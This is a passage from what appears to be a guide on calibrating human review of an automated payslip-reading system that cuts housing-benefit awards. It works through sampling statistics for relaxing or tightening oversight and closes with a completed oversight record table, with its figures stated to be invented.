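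While the office investigates, it returns the function to a stricter level. For reductions, this means sending all 60 a day to a caseworker. Together with suspensions and new claims, they take 19.5 of the 20 hours available, so drafting email replies has to wait. The office should plan for this before launch, because a manager with no spare staff will be tempted to decide that nothing is wrong.

### When the evidence supports less oversight

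A review may also show that the office checks too much. Misread totals usually change a household's apparent income a lot, so small reductions are more likely to be right. About eight of the 30 reductions that go to a caseworker each day are cuts of less than €10 for people with one regular employer. (This number and the sample results below are invented.) The office wonders whether these small cuts could take effect without approval.

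The office decides in advance to check 299 of the reductions, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If 1% of such reductions were wrong, the chance of drawing 299 correct ones would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The office can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If it had found one error, it could claim only that the rate was below about 1.6%.

The check has to catch more errors than the usual review. Caseworkers who catch 70% of errors could miss several in 299 cases and report none, and that result would support an upper limit on the error rate no lower than about 1.4%. The office therefore has a second caseworker calculate each award from the payslip without seeing the system's figure. At five minutes per case, this takes about 25 hours, while dropping the approvals would save about 400 hours a year.

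The office also can't keep drawing new samples until one passes. If the true error rate were 1% and the office drew ten separate samples of 299, it would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one without an error. It should record every sample, including those that failed.

The result applies only to conditions like those in the sample. A sample taken in spring, for example, would contain few Christmas bonuses. The office's sample also excluded agency workers and cuts of €10 or more, so those still need approval where the selection rule calls for it. The office moves only the small cuts to sampled review, which it continues in case the error rate rises.

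This is easy to justify because an error would do little harm and the office can correct it. The review threshold for a €4 cut was 29%, so an error rate below 1% is far lower than necessary. In theory, nine random cases without an error would support a rate below 29%, but so few could easily miss a whole type of payslip. Small errors still matter when they are frequent. At a rate of 1%, about 20 of the 2,000 small reductions a year would be wrong, and the office should correct the ones it finds.

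Rare, severe harms are much harder to rule out. Suppose the law allowed the system to suspend payments on its own, and the office would accept at most one wrongful suspension in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the system met this limit, the office would need to sample 29,956 suspensions and find no errors. At ten suspensions a day, collecting them would take 12 years, and the provider would have replaced the model several times by then. The system got more than 1% of suspensions wrong in tests, so an error would almost certainly turn up much sooner.

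The office could add staged cases to reach the number faster, but these include only the situations that somebody thought of. If no household has wrongly lost a payment during a year of prior approval, the system may have improved, or caseworkers may have stopped every mistake. To find out which, the office would have to examine what the system proposed before caseworkers corrected it. If the office relaxed oversight of suspensions too early, it might not discover its mistake until a family had lost its home.

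### The completed record for lowering an award

The table shows the record for function 3 at launch, before the office has sampled the small cuts. All its figures are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Function | Lowers a household's award when its recorded income has risen; about 60 times a day |
| Context | Housing benefit for 20,000 households; income figures come from the payslip reader; a cut takes effect with the next monthly payment |
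| Legal minimum | Notice to the household; a caseworker's review if it objects |
| Evidence about the system | It misread 30 of 1,000 payslips. About 11 of 60 daily reductions are wrong: 35% of those where outside checks disagree with the system, and 2% of the rest |
| Evidence about reviewers | They caught 35 of 50 planted errors (95% interval 56–81%), including nine of 20 involving bonuses, and wrongly changed two of 93 correct reductions |
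| Oversight level | Selected-case approval when an outside check disagrees or the payslip layout is unfamiliar, about 30 cases a day; a random check of 80 other reductions a month |
| Reasons | A household goes short before back payment arrives, but a caseworker with the payslip can see the error in time |
| Alternative rejected | Approval of all 60, which would take six more hours a day and catch one more error every two or three days |
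| Errors accepted | About three a day get past caseworkers, or nearly five if the detection rate is 56%; about three a week take effect without review |
| Temporary measure | A second caseworker rereads the five largest cuts each day until reviewers have passed a new test with bonuses listed separately |
| Owner | The head of the reductions team, by name, who can require approval of every reduction or switch the function off |
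| Conditions for tightening | Five or more errors in the monthly check; an override rate below 20% or above 32% in any month; serious rent arrears caused by a wrong reduction |
| Condition for relaxing | No errors in 299 randomly chosen cuts of less than €10 for people with one employer; applies only to such cuts |
| Next review | After any model update, change in payslips, change of reviewers or change in the law, and no later than six months after launch |
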